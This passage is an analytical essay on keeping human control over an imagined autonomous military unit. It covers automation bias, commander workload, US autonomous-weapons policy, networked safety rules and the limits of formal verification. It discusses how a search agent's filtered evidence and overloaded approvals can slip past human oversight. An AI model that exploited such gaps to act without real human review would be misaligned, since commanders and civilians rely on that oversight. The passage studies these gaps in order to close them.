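The commander of the example unit has an easier task in one respect, because every proposed target comes with a prompt and the commander can refuse a bad proposal. But no prompt appears when a scout leaves an approved target, or when the search agent wrongly classifies something as not worth reporting, so the commander can't correct those errors.

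How well people understand a machine's advice depends on what the machine shows them. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes what can happen when advice is too hard to understand in the time available. Its example is an imaginary program that tells air traffic controllers how to fit an unplanned landing into the schedule. If the advice often makes no sense to them, controllers may start to ignore it, even when it is right, or they may follow it without understanding it. Because the example is imaginary, it doesn't establish how often either happens.

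An explanation from the search agent would be of limited help to the commander, because an agent that has mistaken poles for rifles can explain its reasoning clearly and still be wrong. To detect this error, the commander needs evidence that the agent has not filtered, such as a call to a village elder or the raw video from which the agent selected its six best frames.

The commander of the example unit can stop any attack, but the battery belongs to a brigade, and a stop order is useless if it arrives after the shells have been fired. The commander's control also depends on whether the machine has to wait for an answer. Under the example unit's rules, a distracted commander delays a strike, whereas the strike would go ahead if the unit fired unless the commander objected. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes American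 targeting doctrine revised in April 2026. The doctrine envisages a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

A commander who has the authority to refuse may still not use it, because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice over other evidence. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it missed 41 per cent of such events, while those without it missed 3 per cent. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it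 about 65 per cent of the time, although correct instruments were in plain view. The students were not soldiers and no lives depended on their answers, so the percentages may not carry over to combat. A commander also may not have correct information to check the advice against.

People can also trust machines too little. In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reported on an aircraft-identification task they gave to 9,000 adults in nine countries. The people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little more, then levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course for commanders could therefore increase automation bias.

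Some officers do overrule machines when the stakes are very high. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. He could reason about the enemy's plans without relying on the satellites, but a commander looking at six figures by a river has much less information to reason from.

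An army can look for signs that its commanders have stopped judging. Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. Suppose that one proposal in ten is wrong and that a commander approves 50 in a row. The chance that all 50 were right is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005,

or about one in 200, so the commander has almost certainly approved at least one wrong target. If the search agent's error rate is unknown, the same record could also mean that the agent is excellent. Trainers could tell the difference by planting known errors among the proposals during exercises and counting how many the commander refuses.

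### How many machines one person can supervise

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to judge one target. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 feared AI would shorten such periods further. A commander who has several minutes for each decision can still run out of time if too many decisions arrive.

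Suppose that the commander spends three minutes on an average proposal, as on the night at the river. If proposals arrive at random at an average rate of λ per minute and each takes s minutes on average, the commander is busy for a share ρ = λs of the time. If review times also vary randomly (in the way that queueing theory calls exponential), the average wait before the commander opens a proposal is

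s × ρ / (1 − ρ).

| Average gap between proposals | Share of time busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10% | 20 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 30% | 1.3 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 75% | 9 minutes |
| 3 minutes 20 seconds | 90% | 27 minutes |

With a proposal every four minutes, the images are on average nine minutes old when the commander first looks at them, which is as long as the gap between approval and impact at the culvert. The commander will probably hurry. If each review takes 20 seconds, like the checks that Israeli officers described, the share of time the commander is busy falls from 75 to 8 per cent and the queue nearly disappears, but most of the judgement is lost too.

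Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested such limits on 42 US Navy personnel in an experiment published in 2007. Each participant monitored 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent new targets, while handling secondary tasks. With 16 missiles, participants performed significantly worse on three measures and lost track of the situation. The results suggested that performance drops sharply once an operator is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. The missiles needed little attention, and participants did not have to decide whether a target was a civilian, so 12 is not a safe number for the example unit.

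A simple formula from the robotics researchers Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich shows why no single number fits every unit. If a robot can work acceptably without attention for a time NT and then needs attention for a time IT, one person can handle at most

NT / IT + 1

robots. A drone that flies itself for eight minutes and then needs two minutes of help gives a limit of five. The formula assumes that the robots ask for help in turn. In an ambush, both scouts and all three weapons may need the commander at once.

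*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that in Ukraine a single strike by a first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through its camera, takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. This is far from one person directing many machines. CSIS regards software as the only way to reduce the crew, but replacing the pilot and the engineer with software does not make the commander's decision any quicker.

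Because unmanned machines carry no crew, Alexander and colleagues accept that a fixed limit on risk to life leaves some room for additional risk. A designer can use that room for less operator control or less reliable parts, but using more for one leaves less for the other. Over a populated valley, there may be little room to begin with.

### Predictability to soldiers nearby

A soldier on foot near the armed ground vehicle has no screen and may never have spoken to its commander. To stay safe, that soldier has to guess what the vehicle will do next. Alexander and colleagues conclude that a machine can be "too clever and flexible to be safe", and that it sometimes has to give up behaviour that would be harmless on its own. Their example is the British rule to drive on the left. A car can safely use either side of an empty road, but two-way traffic is safe only if everyone keeps left.

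Suppose the ground vehicle's software calculates that reversing off the road is the quickest way to let a lorry pass. The manoeuvre is safe on an empty track, but a soldier who expects the vehicle to stop may be standing behind it. A rule that the vehicle always stops adds a few seconds but lets the soldier predict what it will do. Software updates can undo this benefit by changing behaviour that soldiers have already learned.

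In guerrilla warfare, the enemy can also learn the vehicle's habits. If the vehicle always takes the same road at the same hour, guerrillas will mine that road. Designers can let routes and times vary while keeping the way the vehicle turns, stops and aims its gun consistent when people are close. Guerrillas can still exploit this consistent behavior. If the vehicle always stops for anyone on foot, a guerrilla without a visible weapon can stop it by stepping into the road.

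### STPA-Coordination and drone swarms

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a hazard-analysis method built on Leveson's STAMP. An analyst lists the commands each controller can give and asks when giving or withholding each one would be dangerous. Kip Johnson extended the method to coordination between controllers in his 2017 doctoral thesis at MIT. His extension, STPA-Coordination, checks nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding.

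Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, applied it to Valkyrie, a Norwegian military drone swarm. They studied a five-day course with a day and a half of classroom teaching, a day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying. Trainees managed up to three drones and alternated between mission operator, who assigned tasks and watched the results, and vehicle operator, who handled launches, landings and batteries. The researchers collected voice logs, system messages and instructors' notes, and examined two sessions on 1 February 2024. Strong gusts interrupted one session, and trainees completed the other under low cloud.

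In the analysis, the researchers defined the losses and hazards, mapped who controlled what, searched for unsafe commands under each of the nine elements, and then wrote scenarios from which they derived design limits and changes to training. Trainees sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague, especially when swapping jobs. Alerts such as "new detection" sometimes overwhelmed them, so they missed cues or responded late. The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when a link failed or a battery ran low, but trainees were unsure which sensor a drone would favour and whether it would continue a task.

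These findings are useful to a designer. In the example unit, an analyst could ask who may tell Scout 2 to stay at the culvert, and whether the search agent would treat such a message from the strike agent as an order. The study is weaker evidence about the method itself. Stensrud and colleagues report no error counts, and no other team analysed the same sessions with a different method, so their claim that the method is more complete than ad hoc methods is untested. The course also prepared operators for reconnaissance, where overlooking an alert has less serious consequences than it does when the next step is to fire.

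### What American policy requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An official department summary adds that anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons must use appropriate care and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

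The wording is under review. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to issue an update and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have been made public by early December 2026, so the January 2023 text is the latest available. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the role of human judgement.

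According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the directive classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can do both without further operator intervention. The example unit asks for approval of every target, so it would probably count as semi-autonomous, even if the commander looks only briefly. The U.S. Department of Defense excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems from the directive. On a narrow reading, this would leave out both scouts and perhaps the search agent, which selects the people the commander sees. CSIS wants the definition to include software that commands weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

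Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive left key terms ambiguous and allowed officials to waive some senior reviews. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would repeat the ambiguity. It would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that it doesn't detail what this judgement would look like.

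A force could describe both a three-minute review and a 20-second glance as "appropriate", and the directive's phrase gives an inspector no way to reject either. One reason to keep the wording flexible is that a crew defending a ship against missiles can't take three minutes over each one, so a fixed minimum would be useless to them. A usable limit for the example unit would restrict how many proposals the commander receives in an hour, and would depend on how many planted errors the commander catches at that rate. Limiting the number of vehicles would not solve the problem, because one person can easily oversee a hundred quiet ground sensors, but a single search agent that proposes a target every two minutes would overwhelm a commander who needs three minutes to judge each one.

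## Safety rules for every member of the network

A rule that each weapon checks for itself can stop a bad strike even after an overloaded commander has approved it. Hall-May and Kelly, in *Structuring Safety Policy Decomposition*, define a safety policy as a set of rules that govern how entities behave so that they do not cause accidents. In the example unit, the entities are all human and machine members, whoever owns them.

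### What sets a safety policy apart

A design requirement applies to one manufacturer. The company that built the ground vehicle, for example, may have to show that the vehicle can stop within eight metres, which it can do on a test track before delivery. A safety policy governs how the vehicle behaves around other members of the network, such as by keeping it out of any area that the battery is about to shell, so testing the vehicle alone cannot show whether it complies.

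Rules of engagement are orders from a government or commander about when soldiers may use force and against whom. They serve political and legal aims as well as military ones, and can authorise an attack. A safety policy covers only unintended harm, but it also applies to members that carry no weapons, such as two scouts that must fly at different altitudes. The two overlap, and a weapon should fire only if both allow it.

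A security policy protects a network from misuse, mostly by controlling who may read its information or give it orders. Even if the battery checked the strike agent's credentials perfectly, it could still obey the agent's order to shell a crowded road. *Policy Specification for SoS*, a project page from the South Korean university KAIST, notes that existing definitions of policy usually take the viewpoint of an owner who sets conditions for access to a resource. The KAIST researchers want policies that guide how members act together towards a common goal, which is closer to the York idea.

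Shared rules suit a network whose members come and go. The squadron may recall Scout 1 tomorrow, and an ally may lend a drone for a night. Without shared rules, a central designer would have to recheck how everything fits together after each change, and a tenth member would add nine pairs to the unit's 36. With a safety policy, the newcomer's owner mainly has to show that the newcomer can obey the rules. Aviation already works this way, with pilots who have never met flying aircraft from many makers under common Rules of the Air, which Hall-May and Kelly used as a case study. But the rules rest on assumptions about the members known when they were written, so a distance that is ample for the battery's shells may be far too short for a bomb that an ally brings.

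### From a goal to rules

Hall-May and Kelly arrange a policy as a hierarchy, with a broad goal at the top and rules at the bottom. They draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram language that links each goal to the sub-goals meant to achieve it. Their patterns for splitting goals come from KAOS, a method for deriving software requirements. They stress writing down the assumptions behind each split, including what one agent takes for granted about another. For example, the safety of a rule that lets drivers enter a junction on a green light depends on the assumption that cross traffic will stop.

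Suppose the goal is that no weapon of the example unit accidentally injures friendly troops or civilians. An engineer might first split this goal into two cases, people whose presence has been reported and people whose presence has not. For the first case, the engineer might propose a rule that forbids weapon release within 500 metres of any position where friendly troops or civilians were reported in the last ten minutes.

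A person would understand the rule, but a machine could apply it disastrously. Read literally, it measures the distance from the place where the weapon is released. The battery behind the ridge could then shell a village, while the ground vehicle could never fire with soldiers beside it. A machine-readable version has to measure from the aim point. A weapon may fire at point p at time t only if every report r of friendly troops or civilians satisfies

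t − time(r) > 10 minutes, or distance(p, place(r)) ≥ 500 metres.

Here time(r) has to be the time of the sighting. If it were the time the report arrived, a sighting that took four minutes to arrive would look four minutes more recent than it was.

The engineer next identifies which agents can affect the outcome and what each must know. The weapons and the strike agent are obvious examples, but the rule is useless unless other members supply the reports.

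| Member | What it must know | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scouts, and the cameras on the armed drone and ground vehicle | Where the camera is pointing, and the time | Report everyone seen within ten seconds, with place and time |
| Ground sensors | Their own positions, and the time | Report every detection as "unidentified" |
| Soldiers passing through the valley | Their own position | Report it every five minutes |
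| Search agent | All these reports | Pass each one on with its original time, and count unidentified people as civilians |
| Strike agent | The reports from the last ten minutes | Assign no target that breaks the 500-metre rule |
| Battery, armed drone and ground vehicle | The aim point, the same reports, the correct time, and whether the link is working | Check again just before firing, and hold fire if reports have stopped arriving |

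A single ban on firing therefore creates duties for members that carry no weapons, and even for soldiers outside the unit. The ban also means that the battery needs more information than the position and order it has received until now.

### Enforcing a rule inside an agent

The York group showed how to build enforcement into a simple agent organised around a blackboard, a shared internal store through which the agent's parts communicate. One part can record what the sensors have detected and another can read it, and neither depends on how the other works.

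In such a design, the battery's receiver might write each new report of people on the blackboard, and its planner might write an intention, such as "fire at the culvert". A policy checker would compare the intention with the reports and the rules, then mark it as allowed or forbidden. The part that controls the gun would act only on allowed intentions. Because the rule is stored as data, the brigade could change 500 metres to 600 without rewriting the planner.

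In *Safe Tuplespace-based Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, Minsky, Ungureanu and Minsky (2001) similarly kept the formal statement of a rule, which they called a law, strictly separate from its enforcement. Their laws are security policies because they regulate which agents may use a shared store. The York checker instead checks the actions of the one agent it is built into.

A checker compares an intention only with what is on the blackboard, so it will allow a strike on people who aren't recorded there. It also can't stop the gun from firing if another part of the software can send commands to the gun directly. The York group proposed its design as part of a plan to test policies in simulation, where the same analysts can write every agent. But in the example unit, three companies and a brigade would each write a checker, and each might interpret "reported" differently.

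### Old reports and missing reports

A shepherd walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 500 metres in about six minutes. If a scout reports the shepherd 500 metres from a target, the rule would still allow the battery to fire six minutes later, when the shepherd could be standing on the target. A car at 15 metres per second covers the same distance in 33 seconds.

The engineer could let the protected circle grow with the age of the report. After ten minutes its radius would be

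500 + 1.4 × 600 = 1,340 metres for a walker, and
500 + 15 × 600 = 9,500 metres for a car.

One car seen in the middle of the 20-kilometre valley ten minutes ago would close 19 kilometres of it to fire. But the rule stops protecting people too soon if they stay where they are. If Scout 2 reports a family going into a farmhouse at 22:00, the house loses its protection at 22:10, even though the family is asleep inside. A better rule would protect the house until a camera records the family leaving.

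Missing reports are harder to deal with. In the culvert accident, the ground sensors detected an engine and footsteps two minutes before the shells landed, but couldn't identify the people as civilians. A rule that protected only people reported as civilians would have allowed the strike. Counting unidentified people as civilians would have prevented the strike if the sensors' report had reached the battery before it fired.

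That protection comes at a price. If a vehicle passes the culvert every ten minutes on average, the chance that at least one has passed in the last ten minutes is

1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63 per cent.

The rule would therefore prohibit fire at the culvert almost two-thirds of the time, even when the only people there were guerrillas setting up a mortar. The guerrillas' own footsteps would also prevent fire, unless the search agent could match the sensor's report to the men on Scout 2's video. Once the guerrillas understood the rule, they could stay near the road for protection.

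### Members with different rules

Suppose an ally lends the unit an armed drone whose rule bars it from firing within 300 metres of a civilian reported in the last five minutes. The strike agent relies on each weapon's checker to reject targets too close to civilians, so it assigns the drone a target 400 metres from a shepherd whom a scout reported three minutes ago. The drone's checker approves the target because it is outside the 300-metre limit, and the drone fires.

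A joint force can avoid this by applying the stricter figure in each case, here 500 metres and ten minutes. This works when rules differ only in degree, but sometimes they demand opposite actions. On 1 July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were about to collide over Lake Constance. A controller told the Russian crew to descend, while their collision-avoidance device signalled them to climb. The cargo jet's device signalled its crew to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided, and 71 people died. The German broadcaster DW reported soon afterwards that both pilots might have believed they were acting correctly. European officials insisted that international rules gave the device priority over the controller, but the Russian pilot may have been following different rules. Neither instruction was stricter than the other, so the crews needed to agree in advance on which one to obey.

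Armed forces have the same problem with targeting. According to UK Defence Journal, a report on British targeting concluded that allies need to align their policies and procedures before a conflict begins.

Cullen, Karafili and colleagues, in *Policy Support for Autonomous Swarms of Drones*, wrote machine-readable rules for this kind of mixed swarm. In their scenario, drones from two nations and several civilian organisations monitor floods in a country where rebels sometimes attack aircraft. One drone picks up a distress call from a crashed crew and starts searching, but an attack forces it to land. The lead drone plans to send two others through no-fly zones that protect towns. One nation lets its drones cross such zones when people from the coalition are in an emergency, but the other requires permission from its own base.

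A general rule in this policy forbids drones from flying any task that crosses a no-fly zone, but each nation's exception conflicts with it. Cullen and colleagues resolve the conflict by giving the more specific rule priority. They also allow the swarm's membership to change. A drone joins when its owner sends a message, and then takes tasks only from the swarm's leader, unless a person from the coalition asks for help in an emergency.

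In prose, the first nation's exception lets its drones cross a zone only if the zone exists mainly to protect local people, but the formal rule leaves out this condition. A drone that followed the formal rule could fly into a zone that exists for another reason, such as to keep aircraft away from artillery fire. Reviewers who check only that the software obeys the formal rule will not find such a mistake.

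The scenario also assumes that every message arrives and that the swarm never loses its leader. Cullen and colleagues discuss what happens if the drone that heard the distress call is shot down before reporting it, and suggest a rule that would send it somewhere with a better signal first. They also warn that a leader can plan properly only if it knows the other nation's rules, which that nation may want to keep secret. They tested none of this on real or simulated drones, so the work shows that engineers can write such rules but not how well a swarm would perform under them.

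Fixed rules may work poorly when a mission changes. *Mission Support for Drones* (Cullen, Williams and colleagues, 2017) proposed modifying drones' policies during an operation, and reported mechanisms that could make the drones more effective without loss of safety or security. In a related approach, generative policy, every drone starts from a common policy and adapts it to its own abilities and surroundings. But adaptation can leave members with different rules, and a drone that is out of contact will miss the change. The example unit could reduce this danger by giving every rule a version number and an expiry time, with the strictest version as the fallback.

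### Troops under fire

Suppose guerrillas ambush soldiers on the market road from 300 metres away. The soldiers have reported their position, as the policy requires, so the 500-metre rule meant to protect them bars every weapon in the unit from striking their attackers.

An exception can solve part of this problem. Armies already use a "danger close" procedure, in which a commander on the spot accepts the risk of fire landing near friendly troops. The policy could allow fire as close as 200 metres to soldiers who ask for it, if their commander accepts the risk. Under the priority principle that Cullen and colleagues use, this narrower rule would override the general one.

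The exception should not extend to a family in a house 250 metres from the ambush, because the soldiers' commander can't accept the risk on the family's behalf. If the policy contains one special rule for troops under fire and another for occupied houses, neither is more specific, so the priority principle doesn't determine which applies. Someone has to rank the two rules before the ambush, or each company's programmers will do so, perhaps without noticing.

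### The cost of a strict rule

Despotou, Hall May and Kelly (2006), in *Eliciting safety policy and balancing with operational fitness in systems of systems*, accepted that putting safety above everything else can stop a network from doing its job. They proposed that engineers assess the operational consequences of each decision about implementing a policy and justify their trade-offs. They illustrated this with network-centric warfare, in which forces fight by sharing information over a network.

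The example unit shows why implementation matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that soldiers in trouble call for fire within 500 metres of civilians 40 times a year. An average of 0.05 soldiers die each time a call is refused, and an average of 0.1 civilians die each time one is answered with artillery. The armed drone could answer 30 of the calls with a small missile after checking the target again, killing an average of 0.01 civilians per call.

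| Rule | Calls refused | Expected soldiers killed | Expected civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum distance | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 500 metres for every weapon | 40 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 500 metres, except for the drone's small missile | 10 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The third rule leads to the fewest total deaths, but it also leads to the deaths of some civilians who would have survived under the second. Designers can't determine from the table whether that is acceptable, but using it forces them to defend their choice openly. Real figures would also be hard to get, since nobody can observe what would have happened after a refusal.

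Despotou's York thesis, *Managing the Evolution of Dependability Cases for Systems of Systems* (2007), extended the approach to reliability, availability and security, with a systematic method for identifying and justifying trade-offs. Despotou evaluated the method through peer review, pilot studies and industrial examples, which can show that engineers find it usable but not that it saves lives.

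Soldiers object that people who write safety rules tend to overlook the harm that doing nothing can cause. On 8 September 2009, guerrillas ambushed American trainers and Afghan troops at Ganjgal in eastern Afghanistan. The coalition had tightened its rules to protect civilians, and officers at a nearby base turned down repeated calls for artillery. Three US Marines, a Navy medic and several Afghans died. Military investigators blamed poor leadership at the base, so the effect of the rules is hard to separate from the way those officers applied them.

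Wilsher and Chinneck (2012), in *Challenging the 'Safety Sausage Machine'*, object to the preference in many long-established standards for building safety into equipment rather than relying on procedure. They found that this can remove flexibility, and that some military users will happily accept more risk to keep it. For example, an officer following a procedure can make an exception to the 500-metre rule in an ambush, but a lock built into the gun can't. Kumar (2026), writing from the Indian Navy in *Mission success and safety*, asks whether a calculated weighing of risks and benefits suits a force at war, and looks to training and judgement as well as formal tools.

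These arguments are strongest where the people who accept the risk also bear it. A pilot may choose to fly with a smaller margin, and soldiers may ask for shells close to their own position. But the villagers in the valley would bear much of the risk of loosening the 500-metre rule, and nobody has asked them whether they accept it. It would therefore be reasonable to let commanders waive the part of the rule that protects their own troops but not the part that protects civilians.

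### Choosing rules without a list of hazards

*Safety Protocols*, by the Australian defence researchers Cant and Mahony, proposed using safety policies and protocols instead of looking for hazards first and then writing rules to control them, as most safety engineers would. They argued that the search for hazards has no natural end, because anything that might cause something that might cause harm can count as a hazard. The usual techniques also need detailed knowledge of the design, which tends to push safety work towards the end of a project. In their experience with defence projects, the resulting safety argument was sometimes little more than a report that a great deal of analysis had been done.

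The method starts with dangerous flows, the forms of energy or substance that can hurt people, such as explosions, heat, poison and laser light. Engineers can find these with a checklist. They then choose a policy for each flow, which may be to eliminate it, keep it away from people, or protect the people exposed to it. Finally, they write a protocol that sets requirements for what enters and leaves each system, so that the systems together carry out the policy.

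Cant and Mahony tried this on a design for the radar and laser that guide a warship's anti-aircraft missiles. The policy sets aside a region that missiles must not leave and friendly people must not enter. The ship's command system sets the region's limits, which must always exclude a buffer zone around every friendly ship and crewed aircraft. A missile destroys itself if the laser stops lighting up its target.

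They then argued that a missile can't leave the region. Suppose a missile inside the region flies half its distance from the boundary. If its target stays valid, the line to the target lies within the region, so the missile is still inside. If the target stops being valid, the laser switches off and the missile destroys itself before it reaches the boundary. The same reasoning applies from each new position.

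The argument does not need a list of component failures, but it depends on the command system accurately tracking everything that moves nearby. This is difficult around a warship and would be harder in the valley, where the unit would have to track every shepherd and the villagers have not agreed to keep out of any area. Cant and Mahony also admit that keeping the region clear of all friendly aircraft might make it impossible to respond effectively to an incoming threat.

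Cant and Mahony partly accept the objection that nobody can choose good rules without knowing the hazards. They acknowledge that developing a policy resembles hazard analysis, and that engineers may have to challenge proposed constraints with accident scenarios. They also describe their proposal as a framework for thinking about safety, well short of a full method.

The 500-metre rule supports the reply. An engineer could write part of it without imagining an accident, because a checklist of dangerous flows would include the explosion and artillery tables would suggest a distance. But the engineer would be unlikely to ask when a report should expire without first imagining the family asleep in the farmhouse, or to count unidentified footsteps as civilian without imagining something like the minibus at the culvert. Both situations are hazards, whatever the engineer calls them. Rae and Alexander's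 point that no fixed procedure finds every hazard counts against the traditional search, but it applies equally to the scenarios with which Cant and Mahony would test their rules. Cant and Mahony's method is still a good way to produce a first draft of the rules early, while the design is easy to change. The engineers can then look for hazards by trying to construct an accident in which every member obeys the draft.

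## What formal design methods can and cannot guarantee

Engineers who construct accident scenarios by hand will find only the accidents that somebody can imagine. With a formal method, they state a requirement mathematically, as a specification, then derive a design from it or prove that an existing design meets it in every case. If engineers could prove that the battery never fires at a place where people have just arrived, the proof would cover the minibus at the culvert even if nobody had thought of that case.

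In *The Insufficiency of Formal Design Methods* (2004), Bruce Edmonds and Joanna Bryson argued that such methods could never be enough for complex multi-agent systems. They gave two independent arguments, a mathematical one about what programs can do and a practical one about the environments where agents work.

### Two tasks that no program can do

The mathematical argument starts from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that used the first to predict whether the second would stop, and then did the opposite.

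Edmonds and Bryson number all possible programs, and number the inputs in the same way. For each n, they define a "limited halting problem", which is to say which of the first n programs stop on which of the first n inputs. The answer fits in a table with n rows and n columns, with a 1 for "stops" and a 0 for "runs for ever". For n = 2 the table has four entries, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible tables, and one of them is right. A program that stores the right table solves the problem, so a solution exists for every n, even if nobody knows which table is right.

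The other premise concerns the specification language. Kurt Gödel's 1931 work implies that any language able to express basic arithmetic can also express the statement "program x stops on input y". A computer can therefore write the specification of the limited halting problem for any n.

No translator can turn every specification into a program that meets it, even if we consider only specifications that some program meets. If such a translator existed, a user could find out whether program 50 stops on input 80 by writing the specification for n = 80, having the translator produce the program with the right table, and looking up the entry for 50 and 80. The same steps would work for any program and any input, but Turing proved that no method can determine whether a program stops in every case.

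A checker has an easier task, because it is given a finished program and only has to report whether that program matches the specification. Suppose a checker existed that was always right. For n = 80 there are 2⁶⁴⁰⁰ possible tables, a finite number, so a computer could in principle write a program for each table and pass them to the checker until one matched the specification. That program would contain the right table, and looking up its entry for 50 and 80 would again do what Turing proved impossible. So no universal checker can exist either.

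The programs in the second proof are finite tables, about as simple as programs get. All the difficulty comes from the specifications, which refer to what other programs will do over unlimited time.

### Agents that only pass tokens

Edmonds and Bryson invented GASP systems (from "Giving Agent System with Plans") to show that very simple agents can be just as hard to analyse. Each agent has a store of tokens and a fixed list of plans. In every period, each agent gains one token and then follows its current plan. A plan consists of some number of instructions to give one token to a named agent, followed by a test of whether a named agent's store is empty. An agent with an empty store gives nothing. The result of the test determines which plan the agent follows in the next period.

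Three such agents can add 2 and 3. Agent A starts with two tokens and agent B starts with three. The third agent, a "dump" for unwanted tokens, starts with none.

| Agent | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Give one to the dump | Give one to the dump |
| B | Give one to the dump, then one to A | Give one to the dump |
| Dump | Give nothing | Give nothing |

Every plan ends with the same test. Once all the giving is over, the agents check whether B's store is empty. If it is, they follow plan 2 next, and otherwise plan 1. In the first period, the automatic tokens raise the stores to 3, 4 and 1. A then gives one token to the dump, and B gives one to A and one to the dump.

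| After period | A | B | Dump | Next plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 12 | 2 |

A now holds the answer, 5, and keeps it for as long as the system runs.

Larger GASP systems can carry out any computation. The proof relies on a known result about register machines, which are simple computers whose registers each hold a whole number of any size. A register machine needs only two kinds of instruction to compute anything a Turing machine can. One adds 1 to a register, and the other subtracts 1 from a register, unless it already holds zero, and jumps to another instruction if the result is zero.

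Edmonds and Bryson give each register its own agent and each instruction its own plan. An agent whose register should grow keeps its automatic token. An agent whose register should stay the same gives one token to the dump, and an agent whose register should shrink gives two. After a subtraction, every agent has to test the register that shrank, so that they all move to the same next plan. (In the printed proof the other agents test their own stores at this point and could fall out of step, but the correction is easy.)

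Since a GASP system can run any program, no general procedure can answer every question about what such systems will do, including whether B's store will ever be empty. Edmonds and Bryson cite Rice's theorem for this but state it too broadly, as though it covered any way of dividing GASP systems into two groups. That would include whether a system has three agents, which anyone can check by counting them. The theorem applies only to what a program computes, which is also what matters for safety. An engineer therefore can't assume that a network is easy to analyse because its members each follow a few simple rules.

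### What the theorems leave open

An engineer who assesses the example unit needs an answer about one battery and one rule. The theorems rule out a procedure that gives the right answer for every program and every specification, but a procedure could still give the right answer for this battery. One could also give the right answer for most of the programs people write and return no answer for the rest.

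GASP systems also owe their power to stores that can hold any number, however large, and no real machine has unlimited memory. Suppose that each store in the example could hold at most 255 tokens. Each agent would have 256 possible stores and two plans, or 512 states, and the three together would have

512³ ≈ 134 million states.

A computer could simulate the system until a state repeated, which must happen within 134 million periods. By then, the simulation would have covered everything the system will ever do.

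Limiting the specification language also helps, because the second proof depends on specifications that refer to unlimited time and arbitrary programs. If an engineer uses a language that refers only to the states of a finite model, a program can check any specification written in it, such as "The battery never fires after its approval has lapsed."

Designers can also choose systems whose properties are easy to prove. For example, if an approval lapses unless the commander renews it, a few lines of arithmetic give the latest time at which a shell can land. Checking a finished proof is mechanical, even if finding it took ingenuity.

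Such choices reduce flexibility. In 1998, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings advised builders of multi-agent systems to use no more than about ten agents and to limit the agents' complexity and communication. Edmonds and Bryson objected that these limits exclude the settings in which people will need multi-agent systems. The example unit has nine members, which is within the size limit, but a real network might have hundreds. A partial answer is to keep the complicated parts out of the proof. The search agent may be far too complex to verify, but a small policy checker inside the battery can be simple enough.

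Undecidability is also a poor reason to prefer experiments to proofs, because no series of trials can settle an undecidable question for every GASP system either. If B's store has not been empty in a thousand periods, it may still be empty in the next one.

### Model checking and state explosion

Formal verification uses two main techniques. Thoughtworks' *Formal verification* explains that model checking systematically explores a system's possible states, while theorem proving uses mathematical logic to prove that a property holds.

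The cancelled strike on the farm building is a small example of how model checking works. The commander's decision and the strike agent's copy of it can each be "approved" or "cancelled", and the battery is waiting, has an order, or has fired, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 states. The engineer lists the possible steps, including the loss of a message, and asks whether the battery can ever fire on an order given after the commander has cancelled. The model checker follows every path from the start and finds one in which the commander cancels, the message is lost, the strike agent gives the order, and the battery fires. The engineer doesn't have to guess which message will be lost, but the checker can find this failure only if the model includes message loss.

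If approvals lapse after 30 seconds, the model needs a countdown with 31 values and grows to 372 states. The checker can then confirm that the battery never fires more than 30 seconds after the last renewal, provided the clocks agree.

Growth of this kind soon gets out of hand. Suppose an ally's drone brings the unit to ten members, and each can be in 1,000 states. That is a coarse description, since 100 map squares and ten activities are enough to use it up. The unit as a whole then has

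1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ states.

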